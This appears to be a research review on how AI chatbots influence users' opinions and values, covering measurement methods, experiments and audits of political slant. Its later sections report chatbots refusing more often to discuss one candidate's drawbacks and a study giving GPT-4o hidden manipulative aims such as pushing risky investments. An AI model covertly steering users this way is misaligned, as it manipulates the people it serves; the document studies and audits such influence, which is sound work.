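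Free Systems found that only 3 percent of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, while most produced an explanation, analysis or summary. The choice of facts in an explanation can also shift a person's views, so the 3 percent figure is not an upper limit on influence. To measure the effect on people who seek advice, researchers would have to wait until users raise a question themselves and then randomize how the adviser answers. The platform that Velez and colleagues built could be used for this, but only 1,501 of its 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, and those were spread over many contests.

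### A small shift across millions of users

Suppose 10 million people vote on a statewide congestion charge. Without AI, 4.96 million would vote for it and 5.04 million against. Half of the voters use the same chatbot.

| | A small push in one direction | Large pushes that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on users | Support rises by 1 percentage point among all 5 million | Support rises by 10 points among one half and falls by 10 among the other |
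| Votes gained by the charge | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Votes lost by the charge | 0 | 250,000 |
| Final vote for the charge | 5.01 million | 4.96 million |
| Result | Passes | Fails, as it would have anyway |

Ten times as many people vote differently in the second case, but only the first changes the election result. Someone concerned about individual voters might worry more about the second case, while someone concerned about the election would worry more about the first.

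Measuring movement toward whichever side the adviser argued would give an effect of 1 point in the first case and 10 in the second. Velez and colleagues measured movement this way. Their assistant argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, and in an unplanned analysis it moved them about 0.022 and 0.057 SD toward the side it argued. Because these shifts were in opposite directions, the covert group as a whole moved less than 0.01 SD toward basic income. A company with a preferred policy would argue for it with everyone, including people who already favoured it, and the experiment did not test what effect that would have.

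The people who ask directly could account for as many changed votes as the far larger number who receive hints. If 8 percent of the 10 million voters ask the chatbot about the charge, slanted answers would produce the same 50,000 votes by raising support among those 800,000 people by only a little over 6 points.

A push of 1 point would be very hard to find by surveying users. With the precision Velez and colleagues achieved on their hypothetical vote, an experiment would need about 37,000 people in the final survey, instead of 2,566, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Any covert push must appear in the assistant's replies, so an audit of those replies could find it without participants.

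## Can a change in values be told apart from a change in opinion?

An adviser may persuade someone to support a congestion charge by giving them a new belief about it or by making them care more about clean air. Only the second should also change their views on wood stoves or airports, so researchers need questions that distinguish the two.

### Beliefs and weights

Psychologists often treat an attitude as a weighted sum. In the version that Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, use, each consideration c counts for or against something, and each weight w is the importance that a person gives to it:

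attitude = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose Omar considers only how the congestion charge affects air quality and household costs. His belief about each effect can range from −5 (much worse) to +5 (much better), and the weight he gives each can range from 0 to 10.

| | Air (belief × weight) | Household costs (belief × weight) | Attitude to the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 × 3 = −12 | −6 |
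| After a new belief | 4 × 3 = 12 | −4 × 3 = −12 | 0 |
| After a new weight | 2 × 6 = 12 | −4 × 3 = −12 | 0 |

In the second row, the chatbot has told Omar that a similar charge elsewhere cut pollution twice as much as he expected. In the third row, he expects the same cut as before but cares twice as much about it. His attitude is the same in both rows because it depends only on the products, so no rating of the charge can show whether his opinion or his values changed.

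A new weight is not always a new value either, because Omar may give air quality more weight when judging this charge without caring more about it anywhere else. His attitude to a ban on wood stoves can show the difference. He expects the ban to improve the air (+3) and raise household costs (−3). With his old weights of 3 each, the two effects cancel and his attitude is 0. It stays at 0 if he changes only a belief about the congestion charge, or a weight that applies only to the charge. If he gives clean air a weight of 6 in general, his attitude to the stove ban becomes 3 × 6 − 3 × 3 = 9.

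| What may have changed | Question that targets it |
|---|---|
| A belief | How much would the charge reduce air pollution? |
| A weight on this issue | How important is air quality when you judge the charge? |
| A value | How important is protecting nature to you in general? |

Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, asked questions of the first two kinds. Danish students read a newspaper article about a plan to cut welfare benefits. One version stressed that the cut would push people into jobs, and the other that it would create poverty. A comparison group read about terrorism. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the cut averaged 0.55 after the jobs article, 0.36 after the poverty article and 0.44 in the comparison group.

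Readers of the two welfare articles differed in both weights and beliefs. Readers of the jobs article gave more importance to work incentives (0.78 against 0.70) and blamed recipients more for their own situation (0.46 against 0.39). When Slothuus accounted for these and similar answers, the difference in support between the two groups fell from 0.19 to 0.11. *News framing and public opinion* (2012) reports a larger experiment, with 1,537 people, in which changes in weights and beliefs both helped explain the effect of a news article, and beliefs explained more of it.

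These analyses have a weakness that random assignment doesn't fix. Slothuus assigned the articles at random, but not the weights or beliefs, and he measured both only after people had read the article and given their opinion. Someone who has just supported a benefit cut may say that work incentives are important to justify that opinion. His questions about beliefs also asked how "important" each explanation was for why people receive benefits, which some students may have read as a question about weights.

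### Questionnaires and trade-offs

The most common instruments for measuring values come from Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, counts 34 articles that used his theory and 10 that used moral foundations. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, people rate values such as pleasure as guiding principles in their lives, from 0 (not important) to 7 (of extreme importance), or −1 if they oppose them. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of other people and rate how similar they are to each person, from 1 to 6. One item, given in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature." The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items for 19 narrower values, which researchers often combine into four groups:

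- Openness to change covers independence, novelty and pleasure.
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers a narrower subject, the concerns people bring to judgments of right and wrong. It has five scales: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the second half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Some of these are close to policy opinions, including one about rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. A conversation about inheritance tax could easily change a person's answer to that item, and so raise their fairness score, without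 changing how much they care about fairness elsewhere.

The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality (people should end up with similar amounts) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). If an adviser made someone care more about equality and less about proportionality, the old fairness score might not change, but the new equality score would rise and the proportionality score would fall.

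People can call every value important on a questionnaire, but in a trade-off task they have to give something up. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* includes a task in which people choose among three ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. In a typical choice, one option might give the chooser 550 points and the stranger 300, and another might give both of them 500.

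Trade-off tasks also help separate the weight a person gives an outcome from their beliefs about it, because the researcher states the consequences. Suppose Omar would pay £50 a year to prevent five days of bad air, and £80 after talking to the chatbot. His belief about how many days the payment prevents hasn't changed, because the researcher told him the number. But the chatbot may have changed his belief about how dangerous bad air is. Asking what he would pay to prevent a stated number of asthma attacks would be better, because his answer would depend less on his beliefs about consequences.

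### Why one score falls when another rises

Some people give high ratings to everything on a value questionnaire. Researchers usually correct for this by centering, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. Schwartz's reason for centering is that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure the relative importance of each value (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*).

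Centered scores always add up to about zero, so one can't rise unless others fall. Suppose Ruth has the scores below, and after a conversation she rates self-enhancement 0.8 points higher and everything else the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, each group has the same number of questions.

| Group of values | First score | Second score | First score, centered | Second score, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
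| Openness to change | 4.4 | 4.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.0 | 3.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Conservation | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Self-transcendence | 5.0 | 5.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth's centered score for self-transcendence fell by 0.2, but she says she cares about other people as much as before. The lower score correctly shows that this concern now matters less relative to her other values, but reporting that the conversation made her less caring would be a mistake.

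Borg and Bardi also argue that a person's average rating can be meaningful, because people who rate every value low may be less guided by values. Centering would hide the effect of an adviser that made people care more, or less, about every value. It can also change correlations a great deal. In a review of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi cite, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.25 with raw scores and −0.57 with centered ones. The scoring manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), distinguishes between analyses that need centered scores and those that don't. In a study of value change, reporting both raw and centered results is safest.

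### Changes in the scale and in the concept

Two ratings are comparable only if the questionnaire measures the same thing, on the same scale, both times. This condition is measurement invariance. For a single question, a simple model is:

answer = a + b × value + noise

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and a is the answer's starting point. Statisticians distinguish three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same questions measure the same values in every group or at both times. At the metric level, b is also the same. At the scalar level, a is the same too. Equal average answers indicate equal average values only at the scalar level.

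Value questionnaires often don't measure values in the same way across countries. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, several studies using the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire could identify only seven of his ten values, because some neighbouring values had to be merged. In one of the studies, those seven reached metric but not scalar invariance, so differences between the countries' averages may not be meaningful.

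Random assignment means that a and b start out the same, on average, in the adviser's group and the comparison group. It can't keep them the same if the conversation changes how people use the scale or understand the questions. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager gave names to these possibilities in 1976:

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The thing measured | Ruth cares more about nature and raises her rating from 4 to 5 |
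| Beta | The use of the scale | Ruth hears about people who have given up flying, feels ordinary next to them and lowers her rating from 5 to 4, though she cares as much as before |
| Gamma | The meaning of the concept | Ruth used to think of freedom as driving where she likes, but now also thinks of children playing in the street, and rates freedom higher |

An adviser that helps people reflect could easily cause the last two. It gives them examples to compare themselves with, and it may ask what they mean by "freedom" or "fairness". Beta change is a measurement error. Gamma change can be a real and important influence, since Ruth's new idea of freedom may well change what she votes for. But a report that she values the same thing more would be wrong.

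Researchers can test for these changes by fitting one statistical model in which a and b are the same at both times and another in which they can differ. If the second model fits clearly better, they let a and b differ for one question at a time to find where the change is. A change in a or b for some questions suggests that people are using the scale differently. If the questions group together differently the second time, the concept itself may have changed. The test can miss a beta change that affects all the questions about a value alike, because such a change looks the same in the model as a real change in the value. The test also usually needs several hundred people.

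Researchers can check for beta change more simply by having people rate the same fictional person before and after the conversation. If Ruth first gives a weekend conservation volunteer a 6 for caring about nature and later a 5, her scale has probably shifted, and her lower rating of herself may reflect only that shift. To check for gamma change, researchers can ask people for examples of freedom both times, then have readers compare the examples without knowing which group each person was in.

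### Three chatbots that recommended nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's value priorities without recommending anything or mentioning values. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a comparison group, with 50 people in each.

Everyone went through three rounds. In each, they read a real dilemma from the online forum Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a value questionnaire about themselves. The dilemmas set personal goals against obligations to others:

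- Someone has an offer of a better job in another city, but their partner prefers the city where they live now.
- An 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from a family that depends on him for rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, people in the three chatbot groups sent at least five messages to a "thinking partner" or talked to it for ten minutes. It was instructed not to argue for any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same message, asking what was worth weighing. The comparison group read a text of about 350 words, written with help from the same three models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

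To avoid repeating questions, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 items of the PVQ-RR into three forms, each with one item for each of the 19 values. They first tested the forms on 100 other people, and scores on each form correlated with scores on the whole questionnaire at between 0.88 and 0.97. They also varied the order of the forms and the dilemmas, so that the effect of a slightly harder form or a more stirring dilemma would not be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

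Their main outcome was personal focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Each multiplier is the number of questions on a form for one group of values. A score of zero means personal and social values are equally important to someone. Ruth's scores in the table above give −0.70 before her conversation and −0.36 after it, a rise of 0.34 points. Using centered instead of raw scores changes neither this result nor the main finding, because centering subtracts the same number from both halves of the formula.

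Rahman and colleagues compared each chatbot group's change since the first round with the comparison group's change. The intervals in the table are approximations derived from the published p-values.

| Chatbot | Shift toward personal focus (points) | 95 percent interval | Shift in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.37 |

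Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, whose centered score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the comparison group. Each form has only three questions about self-enhancement. The centered score for self-transcendence fell, but the raw score changed little, as in Ruth's case. People gave more importance to achievement and power but did not report a comparable loss of concern for others.

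The three results agree, but they are not independent, because all three use the same 50 people for comparison. If those people's personal focus happened to rise by 0.1 points less than it normally would, all three effects would be 0.1 points too large. The experiment was also too small to rank the chatbots. It could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, and the largest difference between the chatbots was 0.15.

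The cause of the shift is uncertain too. The chatbot groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, and the comparison group about 9, so some of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. The live chatbots could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text only repeated old ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest the models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of each conversation dealt with personal goals and checking whether people who read more about them shifted further.

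People's ratings of the chatbot on seven measures, including quality, likeability and trustworthiness, did not significantly predict how much their views shifted. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in the shift.

### Traces in the written advice

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether people's advice echoed their conversations with the chatbot. Any two texts about the same job offer share some words, so the team compared each person's advice with the chatbot's messages to them and with the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's distinct content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. The advice was also closer in meaning to that conversation. The longest shared run of content words averaged about one and a half, so people had not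 copied whole phrases.

This doesn't prove that the ideas came from the chatbot. If Ruth asks about the partner's career, the chatbot will discuss it, and her advice may mention it because she already had it in mind. The comparison with another person's conversation can't rule this out, because that person may have asked about something else. Researchers could count only the words and ideas that the chatbot brought up first.

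The advice people wrote did not become more alike. The dilemma explained 81 percent of the variation in meaning among the 200 texts, and the writer's group explained 0.6 percent. A researcher who looked only for growing similarity in the texts would have missed the shared shift in people's reported values.

The team did not score which course of action each text recommended, so we don't know whether people who had talked to a chatbot were more likely to advise taking the job. A shift in priorities could matter most directly by changing this advice.

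### What "temporary" means here

In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI. The chatbot groups now differed from the comparison group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This round took a median of about six minutes, so the shift became undetectable very quickly.

About a third of the fading came from the comparison group, where personal focus rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds, while it fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups. The chatbot groups' average value profiles were still more than half as far from their starting point as they had been straight after the conversation. Perhaps advising on one such dilemma after another makes everyone more focused on personal goals, and the chatbots only sped this up. The comparison group's rise may also be due to chance.

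The experiment can't show that the effect disappeared completely. The 95 percent interval for the remaining effect, averaged across the three chatbots, runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2 points. The average effect was initially 0.37 points, so as much as half of it could have remained.

It is also unclear whether time or the new dilemma ended the shift. Someone who has just read about a disabled child losing a carer may answer questions about values differently for that reason alone. The two explanations would be easier to separate if a random half of the participants had spent six minutes on something unrelated before the last questionnaire.

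One difference appeared only in the third round. People in the chatbot groups had become more alike in how strongly they set their most important values apart from their least important ones, though not in which values they put first. Relative to the change in the comparison group, the variation between people on this measure had shrunk by 39 percent of its original size. This could be a real change, or a beta change in which people use the ends of the scale less. The difference remained after Rahman and colleagues adjusted for one kind of scale use, changes in each person's average rating. But they did not test whether a conversation makes people use the ends of the scale less, and with 50 people per group and different questions each time, such a test would probably have missed an effect.

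Even a shift that lasts a few minutes can matter if someone makes a decision during it. Rahman and colleagues argue that the values on a person's mind at the moment of choice predict the choice best. Robert Siebelink filled out his ballot while talking to Claude, so a brief shift could have affected his vote even if his priorities were back to normal by the evening. But it would be misleading to call this a change in his values, because Schwartz defines a value as something that applies across situations, and this priority would have risen for only one task.

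### What would count as a lasting change

A lasting change in someone's values should affect their views on issues they never discussed with the adviser, still be present months later, and change what they choose when they have to give something up for it.

Ordinary political arguments rarely meet the first criterion. Hopkins and Mummolo randomly assigned 3,318 American adults to read either no argument or a short conservative argument about terrorism, crime, health care or economic stimulus. Everyone said, on a seven-point scale, whether federal spending in each of these areas and on poverty should rise or fall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The terrorism argument raised support for spending against terrorism by 4.0 points but support for spending against crime by only 0.4. The stimulus argument moved views on stimulus spending by 5.5 points and had no detectable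 effect on views about the other kinds of spending. None of the four arguments detectably changed views on poverty spending.

Some arguments also shifted views on similar issues. The crime argument raised support for spending against terrorism by 3.0 points, and the health care argument moved views on stimulus spending by 2.7. But a change in opinion about facts can cause this kind of spread even when values stay the same. The health care and stimulus arguments both included the claim that the federal government can't solve complicated problems, and someone who comes to believe this has reason to oppose both kinds of spending, whatever their values. Similarly, Costello and colleagues' conversations about one conspiracy theory lowered belief in others for at least two months. A good test therefore needs a new issue that involves the same value but different facts.

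A change in one opinion that doesn't spread to related ones is also hard to interpret. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found that changing one attitude need not change related ones. A later note, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022), The Journal of Politics 84(2)*, corrects some of the figures but not this conclusion. People may come to care more about clean air but not think of it when asked about wood stoves. Asking about several issues, some of which obviously involve air quality, would help show whether this is the reason.

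The second criterion is hard but not impossible to meet. A person's values usually change over years, but Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effect on reported values was still detectable four weeks later. Unlike their chatbots, that exercise was designed to change particular values.

The third criterion requires a choice because people may merely say that a value has become more important to them. The consequences of the choice should be stated, so that a new belief can't explain it, and the choice should concern something the adviser never mentioned. The table shows how far three experiments on AI advisers meet the criteria.

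| Study and outcome | Undiscussed issues | Months later | Costly choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, value questionnaire | The questions were about life in general, but no shift was detectable after a new dilemma | Not tested | Not tested |
| Teng and colleagues, judgments of particular acts | Not tested | Not tested beyond two weeks | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations to a charity | Not tested | No effect detected after four and a half months | Larger donations straight after the conversation, from money the researchers provided |

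None of these studies demonstrates a lasting change in values. The title of Teng and colleagues' paper refers to moral values, but someone who judges a manager more leniently for promoting a relative may have changed their mind about how much harm this does, about how much family loyalty matters, or only about that manager. Donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' study may have given more because they had learned what a donation achieves.

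This is not strong evidence that AI advisers leave values unchanged, since hardly anyone has tested for it. A better experiment would have some people discuss the congestion charge with an adviser and others talk about something unrelated, then invite both groups to a separate survey three months later. They would fill in a value questionnaire and decide how much of their own pay to give up for something like restoring a wetland, after being told what the money would achieve.

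A new experiment would have to be much larger than Rahman and colleagues' experiment, which could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 SD or more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD on the questionnaire, researchers would need about 800 people per group at the follow-up, if first and later scores correlate at 0.7. If a third of the participants dropped out, they would have to start with about 1,200 per group. Measuring the effect on the choice about pay would require nearly twice as many people, because there is no first rating to adjust for.

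## What can be learned from the adviser's own words?

Experiments on people need hundreds or thousands of participants for each question. Checking the advice itself is much cheaper, because an auditor can put thousands of questions to a chatbot without recruiting anyone. An output audit is a systematic check of what an adviser says, including its framing, emphasis and omissions. It can show which way the answers lean, but not how much they change people's views.

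### Three slanted answers with no false sentence

Lena's father has dementia and can no longer live alone. She asks a chatbot whether he should move into a care home or live with her. The home has trained staff at night, and Lena could keep her job if he moved there. But he wants to live with family, and he would know nobody in the home. All three answers in the table lean toward the care home.

| Kind of slant | Answer |
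|---|---|
| Framing | "His safety is at stake. The home has trained staff at night, and you could keep your job. He wants to live with family, and he would know nobody there." |
| Emphasis | "The home has trained staff at night, who could help if he fell or wandered off. You could keep your job, and with it your income and your pension. He wants to live with family, and he would know nobody there." |
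| Omission | "The home has trained staff at night, and you could keep your job. He would know nobody there." |

Framing is the choice of how to describe the question. "His wishes are at stake" would be just as true, but would support the opposite conclusion. Emphasis is how much space and prominence each consideration gets. An omission leaves out something relevant to the question, here the father's wish. All three answers would pass a fact-check.

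Omissions are the hardest to find because there is no sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to detect them in AI summaries by altering the source and measuring how much the summary depended on a particular fact. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, one that covered the fact and one that omitted it. After they adjusted for the effect of rewording, it told the two apart about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Omissions are even harder to detect in advice like that from Lena's chatbot, because no source document lists what the chatbot should have mentioned.

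### An audit, step by step

The auditor first chooses the questions. An auditor who invents them may pick ones that few people ask, or ones on which he or she already expects a slant. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) instead takes 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. It words each issue neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, and combines these versions with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts.

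Small changes in wording can affect a chatbot's answers. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) audits the use of negation in questions about moral dilemmas. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues in English and Chinese, and found that both the language of the prompt and the model's country of origin affected its slant. The auditor should also vary what the chatbot knows about the user. If the chatbot recommends the care home to sons and living together to daughters, the two slants may cancel out when the answers are averaged.

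Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so one answer is not enough. If the father's wish is missing from three answers in ten, a single try will probably not reveal it. But new questions are worth more than repeats. Suppose the lean of the answers varies between questions with an SD of τ, and between repeated answers to one question with an SD of σ. With q questions and k answers to each, the standard error of the average lean is:

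√(τ²/q + σ²/(qk))

If τ is 20 points and σ is 30, asking 50 questions ten times each gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Asking 500 questions once each also produces 500 answers, but the standard error is 1.6 points.

The next step is coding, in which people or an AI grader record what each answer contains. Costello and colleagues did this when they counted the factual claims in their conspiracy conversations. In *IssueBench*, two people rated 500 answers on a scale from 1 (only favourable to the issue) to 5 (only unfavourable) and disagreed on just 14. An AI classifier then rated the rest. It almost never mistook a favourable answer for an unfavourable one, and most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly". These errors matter for an audit of omissions, because the difference between "only" and "mostly" favourable is whether the answer mentions the other side.

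Finally, the auditor compares the answers with a reference list of considerations. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) set out the ideal behind many such comparisons, an "Overton-pluralistic" response that contains every reasonable answer to the question. The lists can come from several sources. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one benchmark in which people judge whether an answer represents their viewpoint, and another that extracts opinions from online crowd discussions.

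### Ten considerations about a care home

Suppose the auditor's list for Lena's question has five considerations on each side.

| For the care home | For living with Lena |
|---|---|
| Trained staff at night | He wants to live with family |
| Lena could keep her job | He would know the people around him |
| He would have company during the day | Lena once promised not to put him in a home |
| Nurses would manage his medicines | She would notice sooner if he was unhappy |
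| Lena would be less exhausted | It would cost less |

The next table scores two invented answers. To measure order, the auditor pairs each consideration for the care home with each consideration for the other side, and counts the pairs in which the care-home one comes first. To measure evaluative wording, the auditor subtracts the number of disapproving words, such as "lonely", from the number of approving ones, such as "reassuring".

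| Measure | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Care-home considerations covered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Considerations for living with Lena covered | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Share of the words on considerations that go to the care home | 75% | 70% |
| Pairs in which the care-home consideration comes first | 7 of 8 | 25 of 25 |
| Evaluative wording, care home | +4 | 0 |
| Evaluative wording, living with Lena | −2 | 0 |

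In the second answer, Lena would read all the arguments for the home before any against it, and the arguments for it would take up more than twice as much space. An auditor who checked only coverage would miss this and find the answer perfect. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring how the prominence of topics shifts.

Coverage on its own also rewards answers that mention everything imaginable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity:

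coverage = points in both the answer and the list ÷ points in the list

validity = points in both the answer and the list ÷ points in the answer

If the first answer makes eight points and six are on the auditor's ten-point list, its coverage is 60 percent and its validity 75 percent. The two extra points are worth checking because one might be padding, but the other might be a suggestion the auditor should have included, such as trying a two-week stay.

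None of these measures defines the right balance. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), on political bias in news summaries, instructs its AI evaluator to look for both equal representation of all viewpoints and the same proportions as in the source. A summary can't meet both criteria if the article gives one party 80 percent of the space.

### Swapping the sides

Paired prompts don't require a list. The auditor makes the same request for two opposing sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans', and compares how well the chatbot handles each. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other has a few bullet points, the chatbot favours a side, regardless of which policy is better.

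Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers in a pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Companies have since released newer models.

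A chatbot can treat the two sides equally and still give every user a one-sided answer. For example, a chatbot that told every user they were right would pass a test of even-handedness. To catch this, the auditor has to score each answer separately as well as compare the pair. Anthropic also counted how often an answer acknowledged opposing views, and the highest figure it reports is 46 percent, for Claude Opus 4.1. Leaving out opposing views may be fine when the user asked for a persuasive essay.

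### How slanted are the answers?

The measured bias depends heavily on which answers the auditor counts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero.

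OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1 percent of the political responses could show signs of bias.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues' *IssueBench* measures the stance a model takes when nobody has asked for one. The first version (2025) tested eight models from 2024. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70 percent of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, that stance was neutral on 69 issues and clearly favourable or unfavourable on 111. Some of the 111 are uncontroversial, such as domestic violence, but others divide voters, such as gender-inclusive language.

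On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered the same questions on a website. They scored each group from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 points away from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. On half the issues, the models were more extreme than either party. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models mostly wrote against it (about −0.5). The models differed very little from one another. The researchers reached the same conclusions in the later version, with ten models.

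The Washington Post more recently put political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's findings on GPT-5, since the models, questions and scoring all differed. But they make a company's single headline figure a poor guide to what another auditor will find.

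### Looking for what is missing

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether AI models leave religion out of their answers to everyday ethical questions. They asked 27 models 150 such questions, such as how to practise forgiveness or save a marriage after an affair. Only 8.4 percent of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

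Wingate and colleagues needed a standard for how often religion should come up, so they surveyed 1,125 Americans. Participants read questions that one ordinary person might ask another and rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion. The average was around 3, which meant "maybe". The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where the models fell furthest from these expectations. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the gap, and 8.4 percent is not an estimate for everyday ethical questions in general.

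Even the simple pass mark was hard to apply. In one of the paper's examples of an answer with no religious content, the AI advises a user who regrets past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor". A coder could reasonably have counted that as a mention of a religious leader.

### Does a slant in the words move the reader?

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured both the slant of models' answers and the shift in people's views, while Joe Biden was still running for re-election against Donald Trump. They first asked 18 models about the two candidates' policies and collected 48,600 answers. The models refused to describe the drawbacks of Biden's policies 36 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Trump's. Their descriptions of benefits averaged 170 words for Biden's policies and 147 for Trump's.

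In the second part, 935 registered voters divided 100 points between the candidates. Of these, 695 then had five exchanges with one of three chatbots instructed to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Biden's lead among the chatbot users grew from 0.7 percentage points before the exchanges to 4.6 after, which is the paper's best-known result. Compared with the writers, the chatbot users moved about 2 points toward Biden on the 100-point scale. Potter and colleagues describe the writers as additional data, so they may not have been part of the same random draw.

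The table lists the chatbots from most to least favourable to Biden. The last two columns show before-and-after changes, but we can compare the rows because people were randomly assigned to the three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Shift toward Biden compared with writing (95 percent interval) | Change among neutral voters | Change among Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 1.5 (0.2 to 2.9) | +7.0 | +0.8 |
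| Claude-3 | 1.7 (0.4 to 3.1) | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.7) | Not significant | +3.3 |

Neutral voters moved more when the chatbot was more slanted. Trump supporters moved least with the most slanted chatbot, and some complained about its politics. Overall, the intervals overlap so much that the three chatbots may have been equally influential. The subgroups are small and the chatbots differed in more than slant, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, no single formula can convert a slant score into an expected shift, because the same slant may persuade one group and put off another.

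Potter and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Neutral voters whose chatbot wrote more favourably about Biden moved further toward him. But nobody randomized how favourable each conversation was, so a voter who was already warming to Biden may have asked questions that drew out favourable answers.

### Predicting belief change from a transcript

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either benign or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Before and after the conversation, people rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100.

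The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Only one score, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. Shen and colleagues conclude that detecting manipulation is a different task from predicting its effect. That is plausible, but they measured the size of the change regardless of direction, which counts noise as influence, so even a perfect detector might have correlated weakly with their measure.

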